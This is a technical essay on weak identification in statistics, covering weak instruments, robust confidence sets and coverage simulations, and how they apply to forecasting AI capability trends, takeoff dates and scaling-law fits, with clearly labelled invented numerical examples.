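Weak instruments also magnify small violations of validity. The correlation between quarter of birth and schooling is only about 0.01, so even with unlimited data, the instrument does worse than ordinary regression if its correlation with the omitted influences on wages is more than about a hundredth of schooling's correlation with them. Bound and colleagues found a plausible violation in family income, which was about 2.4% lower per head for young children born in the first quarter. Given how strongly incomes persist between generations, this alone would lower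 the children's later wages by about 0.95%, most of the 1.1% wage gap. A weak-instrument-robust test would not detect this violation.

The census data were more informative than the 178-instrument estimates suggest. Staiger and Stock used fewer instruments and a less biased estimator, and put the return to schooling at 8% to 10%, with a typical confidence interval of 6% to 14%. When the only instrument is whether a man was born in the first quarter of the year, the first-stage F is about 66. Most of the weakness came from splitting this fairly strong instrument into many weak ones.

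### What the F thresholds guarantee

The first-stage F statistic compares how well the instruments predict the treatment with how well they would predict it by chance. It averages about 1 for useless instruments. Bound and colleagues note that 1/F is roughly the bias of two-stage least squares as a share of the bias of ordinary regression. By this approximation, about half the bias remains when F is 2, and about a tenth when F is 10. Staiger and Stock proposed an F of 10 as a rule of thumb for a strong instrument.

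In 2005 James Stock and Motohiro Yogo replaced the rule with tables of thresholds that depend on the number of instruments and on how much error the analyst will tolerate. To be confident that the bias is below 10% of the ordinary regression bias, an analyst needs an F above 9.08 with three instruments and above 11.32 with thirty. *On the Stock–Yogo Tables* explains that passing the test supports the conclusion that the bias is no larger than the chosen limit, but not that it is negligible.

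With one instrument, the estimate has no mean, so its mean bias is undefined and the tables limit the error rate of the t test instead. If the analyst accepts a nominal 5% test that rejects the true value up to 10% of the time, the threshold for F is 16.38. When F passes this threshold, many economists report the usual interval as a 95% interval. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022) object in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV* that its guaranteed coverage is only 85%, because the 10% error rate comes on top of a 5% chance that a weaker instrument passes the screen. Even that guarantee requires the analyst to commit in advance to reporting the whole real line as the interval whenever F falls short.

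Londschien also gives 85%, but for an expected F above 10. The expected F is an average over repeated samples, and an analyst sees the F from only one sample. When the expected F is 10, the observed F falls between about 1 and 25 in 95% of samples.

The Stock–Yogo thresholds also assume independent errors of constant variance. Montiel Olea and Pflueger (2013) rescaled the F statistic to allow for unequal variances, clustering and correlation over time, and Andrews and colleagues recommend this version when there is one treatment. The correction would matter for AI models because their results are far from independent.

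### How large F must be for the usual t test

With one instrument, the error rate of the t test depends on the expected F and on the correlation between the errors *ε* and *v*, which economists call endogeneity. Lee and colleagues found that if the analyst knows nothing about this correlation, the usual 5% test needs an observed F above 104.7. In a 2020 draft, they calculated that an analyst who keeps the threshold of 10 would have to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 3.43.

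Lee and colleagues propose a less drastic correction, the tF procedure, which multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on F. The factor is 1.75 when F is 10, falls to 1 at 104.7, and grows without limit as F drops towards 3.84. They applied it to 61 papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2013 and 2019. A quarter or more of the specifications needed standard errors at least 49% larger. Among results that had looked significant with an F above 10, about a quarter were no longer significant.

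Angrist and Kolesár (2021) reply in *One Instrument to Rule Them All* that these corrections guard against a level of correlation that economists rarely encounter. If the correlation is below 0.565 in absolute value, the t test never rejects the true value too often, however weak the instrument. If it is below 0.76, a 5% test never rejects the true value more than 10% of the time. A weak instrument makes the estimate worse, but with only one instrument it also inflates the standard error, which mostly compensates. With many instruments, the standard error stays small, as it did with the random quarters of birth.

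In three well-known studies, including the one on quarter of birth, Angrist and Kolesár estimate correlations of at most 0.47. They explain that the correlation tends to be modest because it roughly equals the gap between the ordinary regression coefficient and the true effect, multiplied by the ratio of the treatment's standard deviation to the outcome's. If the true return to schooling is between zero and twice the ordinary regression estimate, the correlation in the census data cannot exceed about 0.41. The return would have to be about three times the ordinary estimate for the correlation to reach the range where the t test fails.

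Michael Keane and Timothy Neal argue in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) that the t test can mislead even when F is in the thousands, because estimates that err towards the ordinary regression result tend to have smaller standard errors. Most false rejections therefore come from estimates that err in that direction. Angrist and Kolesár accept that this happens but judge an interval by its overall coverage, which can be correct even if most of its misses are on one side.

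The dispute hardly matters for quarter of birth as a single instrument. Its F of 66 is below the threshold of 104.7, but the tF procedure would lengthen the interval by only about 5%. The dispute matters more for weaker instruments, where Angrist and Kolesár's reassurance depends on what economists know about wages, schooling and family size. Nothing comparable limits the correlations in a fitted growth curve. For example, when the data lie far below the ceiling, the estimates of the ceiling and of the curve's position are almost perfectly correlated.

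If a correction is necessary, the Anderson–Rubin (AR) interval is usually shorter than the tF interval. At an F of 16, the AR interval is 15% to 32% longer than the usual interval, while the tF interval is 42% longer. Lee and colleagues prove that tF intervals are shorter on average when both are finite, but this is because AR intervals are occasionally enormous. Li (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models*, compared the two on published data from the *American Economic Review*. The AR interval was shorter in 97% of 127 specifications at the 5% level. Almost half of the results that were not significant under tF were significant under AR.

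### Why screening on F distorts what follows

Many economists compute F first and continue only if it is high enough. When an instrument is weak, this selects misleading samples, because F is large mainly in samples where the instrument happens to correlate with *v*. If *v* correlates with *ε*, the instrument also correlates with *ε* in those samples, which biases the estimate. The overestimated first stage also shrinks the standard error.

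Screening for a first-stage F above 10 can make the usual 95% interval much less reliable. Suppose the true first-stage effect is one standard error from zero and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Over all samples, the interval contains the true value at least 87% of the time. Only about 1.5% of samples have an F above 10, and among those the interval contains the true value only about 17% of the time. If researchers drop the analyses that fail the screen, readers see only the samples that pass.

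Angrist and Kolesár recommend checking only whether the first stage has the sign that theory predicts. They prove that this check roughly halves the median bias, and their calculations show almost no change in coverage. Requiring the first stage to exceed a threshold above zero usually increases the bias.

Isaiah Andrews (2018), in *Valid Two-Step Identification-Robust Confidence Sets for GMM*, compares the usual and robust confidence sets directly. The analyst computes the usual 95% interval, the robust 95% set, and a smaller robust set with, say, 85% coverage. If the usual interval contains the whole 85% set, the analyst reports the usual interval. Otherwise, the analyst reports the robust 95% set. Either way, the reported set contains the 85% set, so its coverage is at least 85% in large samples. When identification is strong, the procedure almost always selects the usual interval, whose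 coverage is then close to 95%.

In the earlier worked example with standard errors of 0.01, the 85% AR set runs from 1.80 to 2.23. The usual interval, 1.71 to 2.29, contains it, so the analyst can report the usual interval. With standard errors of 0.10, the 85% AR set runs from 0.78 to about 50, which extends far beyond the usual interval of −0.92 to 4.92. The AR set fits inside that interval only if the analyst lowers its confidence level to about 62%. The size of that drop measures how misleading the usual interval could be.

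This comparison suits fitted curves better than the F statistic does. Estimating a curve's ceiling or takeoff date involves no first stage, so there is no F statistic, but an analyst can still compute both the robust set and the usual interval from the moment conditions. If there are more conditions than parameters, the robust set should come from a test that loses little power when identification is strong, such as the combination of K and S statistics that Andrews uses. Otherwise, the robust set may extend beyond the usual interval even with good data.

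### The Phillips curve

The closest economic parallel to a capability trend is probably the New Keynesian Phillips curve, which relates inflation to expected future inflation, past inflation, and a measure of economic activity such as the output gap. Economists cannot observe expectations directly, so many substitute the inflation that actually followed. If expectations are rational, the forecast error is unrelated to anything known beforehand, so earlier economic data are valid instruments. They are also weak, because once the equation includes past inflation, little else helps predict next quarter's inflation.

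Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock (2014), in *Empirical Evidence on Inflation Expectations in the New Keynesian Phillips Curve*, estimated many versions of the curve on a common US dataset. They varied choices on which reasonable economists differ, such as the measures of inflation and activity, the instruments and the sample period. The estimates differed enormously across specifications, and weak identification also left considerable uncertainty within each one. They concluded that researchers had learned as much about the curve as they could from aggregate time series, and that progress would require new data and new ways of identifying it.

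A robust confidence set would show the uncertainty within a specification, but not the scatter between specifications.

A capability series shares both problems. It records only one history, its successive observations are related, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about which AI models to include, when to start, which tasks to use and which curve to fit. METR's 14 re-estimated AI models are also far fewer than the roughly 250 quarters of postwar US data. But the data determine the slope of METR's trend well, so the parallel does not extend to it.

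Yogo's study of consumption and interest rates also used short national series. When Moreira and Schlemper allowed for unequal error variances, the K interval covered the whole real line for five of the eleven countries, while the conventional interval was finite for all eleven. Yogo used a grid search to find his published AR interval for Canada, which runs from −0.77 to 0.11. The exact calculation gives −0.55 to −0.16, which excludes zero.

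Most economists still don't use these methods. Lee and colleagues found AR tests or intervals in fewer than 3% of the specifications in their sample. Papers report the first-stage F, which warns of weak identification, far more often. Andrews and colleagues found at least one in 15 of 17 papers from the same journal.

### How to run a coverage simulation

A coverage simulation shows how often a procedure captures the truth when the analyst knows the truth. Andrews and colleagues ran one for 124 published specifications. For each, they treated the published estimates as the true values, drew new first-stage and reduced-form estimates with the same variances and correlations, and checked how often the t test rejected the true *β*. A forecaster could do the same for a fitted trend:

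1. Choose a curve and a true value for every parameter, such as an S-curve whose ceiling is ten times the latest time horizon.
2. Keep the real release dates and the real number of AI models.
3. Generate artificial horizons from the curve and add errors of realistic size. AI models that share tasks or a developer should have correlated errors.
4. Run the full forecasting procedure on the artificial data, including any choice between curves or removal of outliers.
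5. Record whether the interval contains the true value, on which side it misses, how long it is and whether it is finite.
6. Repeat this several thousand times to estimate the coverage. With 10,000 runs and true coverage of 95%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.
7. Start again with other true values, including some that the data could barely distinguish, such as ceilings a hundred or a thousand times higher.

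Without step 4, the screening example would have looked harmless. Step 7 matters because a simulation run only at the estimated values has the same weakness as the bootstrap. Coverage has to hold whatever the true values are, so the forecaster should report the lowest coverage found over the plausible values as well as the average.

The worked example with standard errors of 0.10 is a useful check on the code. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.15, the true ratio is 2. The usual 95% interval contains 2 in about 88% of samples, and the AR set contains it in 95%. When the usual interval misses 2, it almost always lies entirely below it.

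## Applying the test to a fitted trend and its forecast

When forecasters regress the logarithm of time horizons on release dates, the date is its own instrument. A first stage would regress the date on itself and always fit perfectly, so the first-stage F statistic is infinite and cannot show when the trend is poorly determined. For the slope of a straight-line trend, the Anderson–Rubin (AR) test is the same as the ordinary t test, so it adds nothing.

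The test becomes useful for quantities other than the line's coefficients. Forecasters usually want to know when a trend will reach some level, where it will stop, or whether it will accelerate to infinity. The date of reaching a level is a ratio of two estimates. A ceiling, or a date at which the trend reaches infinity, affects the curve only if the curve bends. All of these quantities can be weakly identified even when every AI model lies close to a straight line.

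### A crossing date is a ratio

Let *y* be the logarithm of the horizon to base 2, and suppose that it follows *a* + *bt*. The line reaches a threshold *L* at the date *τ* = (*L* − *a*)/*b*, which is the distance still to go divided by the speed. To test a proposed date *τ*₀, an analyst checks whether the fitted line's height at *τ*₀ differs from *L* by more than chance would explain:

(*L* − *â* − *b̂τ*₀)² / (*s*²<sub>a</sub> + 2*τ*₀*s*<sub>ab</sub> + *τ*₀²*s*²<sub>b</sub>).

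This is the one-instrument AR statistic, with the distance *L* − *â* in place of the effect on the outcome and the slope *b̂* in place of the effect on the treatment. The set of all dates that pass the test is called the Fieller set, after Edgar Fieller, who published the method in 1954. Hirschberg and Lye explain in *Inverting the Indirect* that the Fieller and AR intervals coincide whenever there is one instrument for one treatment. The straight-line approximation behind the usual standard error is called the delta method.

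They also draw the comparison as a picture, with the trend's slope on the horizontal axis, the distance on the vertical axis, and an ellipse around the two estimates to show their uncertainty. Each possible crossing date is the steepness of a line through the origin, and the Fieller set contains every date whose line touches the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the trend's slope is zero, the lines can be arbitrarily steep, so the set is unbounded.

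So the set of crossing dates is bounded exactly when the slope is significantly different from zero. The slope's squared t statistic is the counterpart of the first-stage F, but only for crossing dates. For a takeoff date, the relevant statistic is the one for the curvature, so no single number measures how strongly a whole trend is identified.

### An invented example with seven AI models

Suppose a company releases seven AI models four months apart, at steps *t* = −3 to 3. Their horizons double once per step on average, with a residual standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and the threshold is ten doublings above their mean. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of a single extra parameter.

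The straight line reaches the threshold at step 10. Its slope has a standard error of 0.5/√28, or 0.094, so it is more than ten standard errors from zero. Seven observations and two coefficients leave five degrees of freedom, for which the t cutoff is 2.57. The condition for keeping a date is

(*τ*₀ − 10)² ≤ 2.57² × 0.5² × (1/7 + *τ*₀²/28).

Solving it gives dates from 8.0 to 13.3 steps after the midpoint, or 20 to 41 months after the latest AI model. The Wald interval is similar but somewhat earlier.

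The analyst now adds a quadratic term to allow the trend to curve, and estimates its coefficient as 0.03, with a standard error of 0.055. The estimate is about half a standard error from zero, so most analysts would see no evidence of curvature. The residual deviation stays at 0.5 to keep the comparison simple. In an exact refit it would rise to about 0.54, because the extra term uses up a degree of freedom and explains very little.

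| Fitted curve | Best estimate of crossing | Wald interval | Inverted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 8.0 to 13.3 |
| Quadratic | 8.1 | 1.6 to 14.6 | 5.3 onwards, with no upper end |

The Wald interval for the quadratic starts at step 1.6, between the fifth and sixth AI models, when horizons were still about eight doublings short of the threshold. It ends at step 14.6, although nothing in the data justifies ending it there. The delta method calculates both endpoints by replacing the curve with its tangent at step 8.1, which approximates the curve poorly that far away.

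The test compares the curve with the threshold separately at each date, and the inverted set contains the dates it does not reject. The cutoff is 2.78 standard errors, for four degrees of freedom. At step 5, the fitted curve is 4.4 doublings below the threshold, which is 3.5 standard errors, so the test rejects that date. At step 30, the curve is 47 doublings above the threshold, but the standard error there is 49 doublings, so the test does not reject that date. As the proposed date moves towards infinity, the test statistic approaches the squared t statistic of the curvature, just as the AR statistic approaches the first-stage F. The curvature's t statistic is 0.55, far below the cutoff, so the set has no upper end.

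With the slope at its estimated value, the trend never reaches the threshold if the curvature is below −0.025, because the curve peaks too low. That value is only one standard error below the estimated curvature. If the true curve is like this, there is no crossing date for the set to contain, and the set's lack of an upper end is the only sign of this possibility.

The confidence set also includes all dates before step −10.8. A parabola that bends upwards falls before it rises, so it could have crossed the threshold long ago. Earlier AI models were far below that level, so the analyst can discard these dates. The set's end points are the real roots of a fourth-degree polynomial, and Moreira and Schlemper note that their root-finding method extends to such polynomial conditions. A search over steps 0 to 50 would have given a false upper limit of 50.

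With so few observations, the exact coverage of these sets depends on normal errors. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) extends the construction to a much wider class of distributions. Resampling can also help if the analyst applies it to the test statistic rather than the ratio. A valid set must sometimes be infinite, and most other alternatives to Fieller's method violate this requirement, but the paper exempts a bootstrap of this kind, which it credits to Hwang.

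### Exact regions for curves that are not linear

The subset AR test's proof of validity excludes data that trend over time. An older method, which H. O. Hartley proposed in 1964, avoids this problem by treating the dates as fixed numbers. Furlan and Mortarino's *Comparison of exact and approximate simultaneous confidence regions in nonlinear regression models* gives the details and applies the method to growth curves with ceilings.

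The analyst proposes values for all *k* parameters, computes the errors that they imply, and regresses these errors on *k* chosen variables. The test statistic is

(explained variation / *k*) / (unexplained variation / (*n* − *k*)).

The procedure is an AR test in which the *k* variables serve as instruments. As in the linear case, the F cutoff is exact if the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, no matter how nonlinear the specification is. With 14 AI models and three parameters, the 95% cutoff is 3.59.

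The choice of variables affects the test's power but not its coverage. Furlan and Mortarino follow a 1983 proposal to use the curve's derivatives, which show how much its height at each date would change if one parameter changed slightly. For a straight line, these are a constant and the date. For an S-curve in logarithms, far below its ceiling, they amount to a constant, the date and a series that grows exponentially. Including the exponential series lets the test check for the first signs of a slowdown. The derivatives must be calculated at the proposed parameter values, not at the estimates, which could be far from the truth.

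Furlan and Mortarino fitted the Bass model, a standard curve for the spread of a product through a market of limited size, to Algerian gas production and Austrian solar heating. They compared Hartley's exact region with the usual ellipsoid around the estimates. For the three-parameter curve, the ellipsoid contained 71% of the exact region for gas and 44% for solar heating. With six parameters, it contained 6% and 33%. In the six-parameter solar case, 98% of the ellipsoid lay inside the exact region, so the ellipsoid was mostly too small.

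Furlan and Mortarino also generated 1,000 artificial series from each fitted curve to measure coverage. The usual region's coverage worsened as the noise or the number of parameters grew. The exact region's coverage also fell with more noise, though by less. They do not explain this drop, which in theory should not happen if the errors are independent and normal. A forecaster who uses the method should therefore check its coverage on artificial data and not rely on the word "exact".

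Hartley's region covers all parameters together, but an exact test sometimes exists for only some of them. Cook and Witmer (1984), in *A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature*, show that one exists for the non-linear parameters when all the others are simple multipliers, such as an intercept or a slope. Fixing the non-linear parameters at a proposed value makes the rest of the specification linear, so the test doesn't depend on the unknown multipliers. This works for the date at which a trend goes to infinity, but not directly for the ceiling of an S-curve in logarithms, because the curve's timing and speed are also non-linear parameters.

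Curved models do not always need special methods. Cook and Witmer analyzed an experiment on 35 pens of turkeys, whose weight rose towards a limit as they received more of an amino acid. The usual 95% interval for the rate parameter, −9.58 to −4.67, was close to the exact one, −9.68 to −5.06. The highest dose took the birds about 96% of the way from the starting weight to the fitted limit, so the data covered the part of the curve that flattens out. Forecasters have no observations from that part of the curve when AI capabilities are still far below their ceiling.

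A popular measure of non-linearity did not reliably predict when the usual interval was safe to use. It gave a false alarm in the turkey experiment, and it gave no warning for a ratio whose denominator was three standard errors from zero, even though the exact interval was 32% longer than the usual one. Computing both intervals, as in the two-step method for GMM, is a more direct check.

### Parameters that disappear when a coefficient is zero

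Suppose a new training method adds an S-shaped jump of unknown size and timing to an otherwise steady trend. The specification is *y* = *a* + *bt* + *q* × *g*(*t*, *r*) + *e*, where *q* is the height of the jump, *r* is its date, and *g* is its shape. If *q* is zero, *r* has no effect on *y*, so the data cannot identify *r*, and they identify it only weakly if *q* is small.

*Estimation and Inference With Weak, Semi-Strong, and Strong Identification* (Andrews and Cheng, 2012) works out how estimates and tests behave in this situation. As in the theory of weak instruments, the coefficient *q* is allowed to shrink as the sample grows. If *q* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* or faster, the estimate of *r* does not converge on the true date, however large the sample. If *q* shrinks more slowly, the estimate does converge, but less quickly than usual. If *q* stays well away from zero, the ordinary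 theory applies.

An erratic estimate of *r* can also make the standard errors of other parameters erratic, because software uses that estimate to compute them. Cheng (2014), in *Uniform Inference in Nonlinear Models with Mixed Identification Strength*, shows that in a specification with several such terms, one poorly identified term can affect inference about all the parameters. For example, doubt about whether a trend had an early jump could distort a test for a later one.

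An earlier paper, *Robust Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression under Weak Identification* (Cheng, 2008), calculated how badly ordinary 95% intervals can perform. With a logistic *g*, worst-case coverage in large samples was 73% for one of the two parameters and 64% for the other. With another common transformation, it was 53% for one parameter, and only 2.3% with a resampling method. Cheng's robust interval had 93.4% coverage in that case with 100 observations.

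To construct the robust interval, the analyst first checks the t statistic for *q*. If it is large, the analyst uses the ordinary cutoff, and if it is small, the largest cutoff that any degree of weak identification could require. In the *Supplement* to their 2012 paper, Andrews and Cheng applied a more refined version of this idea to instrumental variables and found that it had essentially the same power as the conditional likelihood ratio test.

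Testing first whether *q* is zero, and using ordinary methods if it isn't, does not avoid the difficulty. The usual theory for that test also fails, because *r* has no meaning when *q* is zero. Gallant (1975), in *Testing a Nonlinear Regression Specification*, identified this problem long before economists studied weak instruments. Ma and Nelson (2012), in *The Superiority of the LM Test in a Class of Models*, show that the Wald test for a parameter like *r* has the wrong error rate when *q* is small relative to its estimation error. They recommend a Lagrange multiplier test instead.

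These large-sample results don't automatically apply to AI trends. Cheng's theory requires independent or stationary observations, but calendar time only increases. *Nonlinear Cointegrating Regression under Weak Identification* (Shi and Phillips, 2012) extends the theory to an explanatory variable that behaves like a random walk, but release dates don't behave that way either. The exact test described by Cook and Witmer does not need stationarity. For a proposed date *r*₀, the analyst regresses *y* on a constant, *t*, *g*(*t*, *r*₀) and the derivative of *g* with respect to *r*, and keeps *r*₀ if the coefficient on the derivative is not significant. With seven AI models, this leaves only three degrees of freedom.

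### Curvature, ceilings and takeoff dates

A quadratic term doesn't need this test, because its coefficient is only imprecise. In the invented example, the ordinary interval for the coefficient is −0.12 to 0.18. Problems arise when the forecaster uses the curvature to calculate a ceiling or a date.

For an S-curve, it helps to work with one divided by the ceiling. A reciprocal of zero means an infinite ceiling and purely exponential growth. As the reciprocal rises, the curve falls behind the exponential. Because the reciprocal has a measurable effect on the curve near zero, an analyst can test values of it in the ordinary way and convert those that pass back into ceilings. If zero passes, the set of ceilings has no upper limit. Searching over the reciprocal also lets the analyst include an infinite ceiling in a short search range.

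An analyst could learn very little about a ceiling from seven AI models. Suppose that growth far below the ceiling is one doubling per step, the scatter is again 0.5 doublings, and the latest AI model has reached half the ceiling. The S-curve then departs from the best-fitting straight line by only about 0.7 of a standard error. Even an analyst who knew exactly what bend to look for would seldom detect it. The bend quickly becomes easier to detect with later releases, because the shortfall from exponential growth widens as the curve approaches its ceiling.

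A date of takeoff to infinity is also a ratio. One simple curve of this kind is

*y* = *a* − *bT* ln(1 − *t*/*T*),

where *T* is the takeoff date and *b* is the growth rate at *t* = 0. When *T* is far away, the curve is close to *a* + *bt* + (*b*/2*T*)*t*², so the curvature *c* is *b*/2*T*, and *T* is roughly *b*/2*c*. The takeoff date is the slope divided by twice the curvature, and a curvature of zero puts it at infinity.

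With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.03, the estimated takeoff is 16.7 steps after the midpoint. The delta method's interval runs from −68 to 101, which is wide enough to look uninformative. If the curvature had by chance been estimated at 0.10, the estimated date would be 5.0 and the interval would shrink to −2.7 to 12.7, because its width depends on one over the square of the estimated curvature. Yet 0.10 is still less than two standard errors from zero, so the data would remain compatible with a straight line and no takeoff. Chance can therefore give the delta method's interval a near upper limit when the inverted set still has no upper limit.

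The exact test gives the same result. As the proposed takeoff date goes to infinity, the test becomes the ordinary t test for curvature. It therefore does not reject very late takeoff dates whenever the curvature is not significant.

### From parameters to forecasts

Projection, which Dufour and Taamouti used for single coefficients, also works for forecasts. The forecaster computes a forecast from every combination of parameters in the joint confidence region and reports the full range of results.

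As with single coefficients, projection gives a wider interval than necessary. In the straight-line example, projecting the region for the intercept and slope gives crossing dates from 7.5 to 14.8, compared with 8.0 to 13.3 from testing the dates directly. For forecasts from the quadratic, projection makes the intervals about 60% wider. Testing the forecast itself is therefore better where possible. For curves that are linear in their parameters, such as polynomials in time, this gives the ordinary interval for the height of the curve at a given date.

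Weakly identified parameters do not necessarily spoil forecasts. For example, two S-curves can have the same exponential part but ceilings ten and twenty doublings above the latest AI model. Their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, but their forecasts differ by only 0.003 doublings one step ahead and 0.09 six steps ahead. The data cannot distinguish the two curves, but this hardly matters for the next two years. The gap grows to one doubling ten steps ahead and five doublings fifteen steps ahead.

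Projection only considers combinations of parameters that fit the data together, so it pairs a high ceiling only with values for the curve's timing and speed that fit the data at that ceiling. Combining the highest plausible ceiling with the fastest plausible growth would exaggerate the uncertainty, since the pair might fit the data badly. Fixing the ceiling at its best estimate would understate the uncertainty about distant dates.

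Curvature matters sooner in the seven-model example, because the quadratic forecast is imprecise as soon as the data end. One step ahead, the straight line's 95% interval for the height of the trend is 2.9 to 5.1 doublings above the mean, and the quadratic's is 2.2 to 6.5. At step 10, the straight line's interval is 7.5 to 12.5 and the quadratic's is −1.9 to 27.7. The quadratic's interval is about twice as wide as the straight line's at step 1 and about six times as wide at step 10.

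### What work on extrapolating from instruments adds

Economists face a similar problem when they extend the effect of a treatment beyond the people they observed. An instrument lets them estimate the effect on the people it pushes into treatment, but a government may want to know the effect on everyone. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* studies the common solution of fitting a polynomial that relates people's outcomes to their probability of treatment, then extending it to probabilities outside the data.

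The first-stage F statistic can be very large in this setting even when the extrapolation is almost worthless. F is large whenever the instrument gives some people a higher probability of treatment than others. But fitting a polynomial of degree *M* requires at least *M* + 1 distinct probabilities, so probabilities that cluster around two values can determine a straight line but not a cubic. In simulations with a quadratic, the classical Wald test rejected a true hypothesis 14% of the time instead of the intended 5% when the data only partly identified the parameters.

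Release dates can cluster too. If three of the seven AI models in the invented example had come out at step −3 and the other four at step 3, the data would contain no information about curvature, because a parabola through two dates can bend by any amount without fitting any worse. Yet the standard error of the slope would fall from 0.094 to 0.064, which might lead a forecaster to conclude that the trend was better determined. A good fit and a precise slope don't show that the data can support a more flexible curve.

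The parallel is imperfect because economists have to estimate the probabilities of treatment, while forecasters know the release dates. The corresponding coefficients in economics can therefore be weakly identified, whereas curvature in time is only imprecise. This difference would disappear if a forecaster plotted capabilities against an estimated quantity, such as undisclosed training compute.

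The paper's method tests a chosen linear combination of the parameters directly, using a refinement of projection, and is nearly as precise as the Wald interval when identification is strong. It is relevant to forecasting because a polynomial's value at a future date is such a combination. The paper applies the test to data on whether declining to prosecute minor offenses reduces reoffending. It finds that robust and classical methods lead to substantially different conclusions, and that weak identification is a particular concern for higher-order polynomials.

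### Shocks that have not happened yet

All the sets so far describe the underlying curve, but an actual AI model will lie above or below it. If deviations from the trend are independent, allowing for a new model's deviation widens the range of crossing dates in the straight-line example only slightly, from 8.0–13.3 to 7.7–13.6. The wider range contains the dates at which a newly released AI model could plausibly be at the threshold.

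Deviations that last are a bigger problem. Suppose each AI model starts at its predecessor's level and gains one doubling on average, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.5. Shocks then accumulate, so a breakthrough raises the whole future path. If the latest AI model is at its expected level, the 95% interval at step 10 is 10 doublings plus or minus 5.0, compared with 2.8 when the deviations are independent. The range of crossing dates becomes 6.8 to 20.8. About half of the variance at step 10 comes from future shocks, which no confidence set for the past trend includes.

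Seven observations cannot show reliably whether shocks last. Flynn, Meinert and Sastry (2026), in *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, find that this uncertainty makes forecasts more persistent and causes them to over-react at long horizons. To see why persistence rises, suppose that a shock retains either 50% or 90% of its size at every step, and that the two rates are equally likely. The expected remainder is 70% after one step and about 17% after ten. Nearly all of that 17% comes from the 90% case, and a constant retention rate of 84% would give the same result. Averaging over growth curves has a similar effect, because the fastest-growing curves dominate the average at distant dates.

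### What the transferred test assumes

The test assumes that the functional form is correct. The straight-line set of 8.0 to 13.3 has 95% coverage only if the true curvature is zero. With a curvature of 0.10, which is well inside its own confidence interval, the trend would cross the threshold at step 6.4, outside the set. With as many moment conditions as parameters, the set cannot be empty, so the test cannot detect a wrong functional form. Adding *t*² as an extra instrument for the straight line would make an empty set possible, but this could only detect curvature large enough to stand out from the noise. Much smaller curvature may matter for a distant forecast.

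The exact versions also need independent, normal errors with equal variance. Hirschberg and Lye stress that the standard AR test is robust to weak instruments but not to unequal variances or correlation over time. If successive errors in the seven-model example have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the slope is about 1.6 times the one an analyst would typically report. This is partly because correlated errors drift together, so the fitted line follows some of that drift and the remaining scatter looks too small. Economists routinely correct for correlation in large samples, but seven or even fourteen AI models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

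Finally, the same curve has to hold throughout the data and up to the forecast date. Suppose growth had risen from one doubling per step to two after step 1, so that only the last two AI models reflect the new pace. The estimated curvature would be about 0.12 on average, or 2.2 standard errors, which is below the cutoff of 2.78. An analyst who therefore kept the straight line would typically get a set of crossing dates from about 6.0 to 10.8, which excludes the true date of 5.7. A break after the latest release would not appear in the data, so a forecaster has to allow for it using other evidence.

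## Scaling laws fitted to controlled training runs

Researchers who fit scaling laws train their own models, often hundreds of them, and choose the size of each model and the amount of text it is trained on. They can also hold the architecture and the type of data fixed. A forecaster who fits a trend to METR's time horizons has to use whatever models companies release. Scaling laws should therefore be among the best-determined curves in AI forecasting.

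The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

Here *L* is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *N* is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and data because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited training data. *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

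Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five parameters from more than 400 training runs, using models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, to learn how to divide a compute budget *C* between size and data. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations (FLOP), so the formula implies that the best size grows as *C*<sup>a</sup>, where *a* = *β*/(*α* + *β*). They estimated *a* at 0.46, and two other methods that did not use the formula gave 0.50 and 0.49. Size and data should therefore grow at roughly the same rate as compute increases. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and about 20 tokens per weight. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same compute.

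### How the irreducible loss trades off against an exponent

Suppose a laboratory trains AI models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, using so much data that the last term is negligible. The table shows three invented curves with roughly realistic values, with *N* in hundreds of millions.

| *E* | *A* | *α* | Loss at 100 million | 200 million | 500 million | 1 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
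| 1.70 | 0.897 | 0.296 | 2.597 | 2.431 | 2.257 | 2.154 | 1.816 |
| 1.80 | 0.800 | 0.350 | 2.600 | 2.428 | 2.255 | 2.157 | 1.871 |
| 1.90 | 0.705 | 0.430 | 2.605 | 2.423 | 2.253 | 2.162 | 1.936 |

Within the range of the data, the outer curves stay within 0.005 of the middle one, but at 100 billion weights they differ from each other by 0.12. That difference matters because loss falls slowly with size. To reach a loss of 1.95, the laboratory would need 7.5 billion weights on the first curve, 12 billion on the second and 47 billion on the third.

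Over a narrow range, the data show the curve's height, its slope and a slight bend. Estimating three parameters requires all three features, and noise easily hides the bend. A lower floor with a slower decline then looks the same as a higher floor with a faster one. *Skaling* (2026) describes the result as wide valleys in which the other coefficients shift to offset changes in *E*. A wider range makes these curves much easier to tell apart. If the sizes covered a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, the best curve with *E* = 1.70 would differ from the middle curve by up to 0.025, rather than 0.0034.

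*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows the problem in real training runs of models with 4 to 34 million weights. Scaling laws fitted to different samples of runs agreed near the data, but their estimates of *E* varied widely. Assumptions about *E* can also change which design looks better, as in the paper's comparison of two places to put the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network. The fitted curves predict that placing these layers after each sublayer eventually works better if each design has its own *E*, but that placing them before stays ahead if the designs share one. The paper recommends placing them before, partly because that design did better near the data, where the curves are more reliable.

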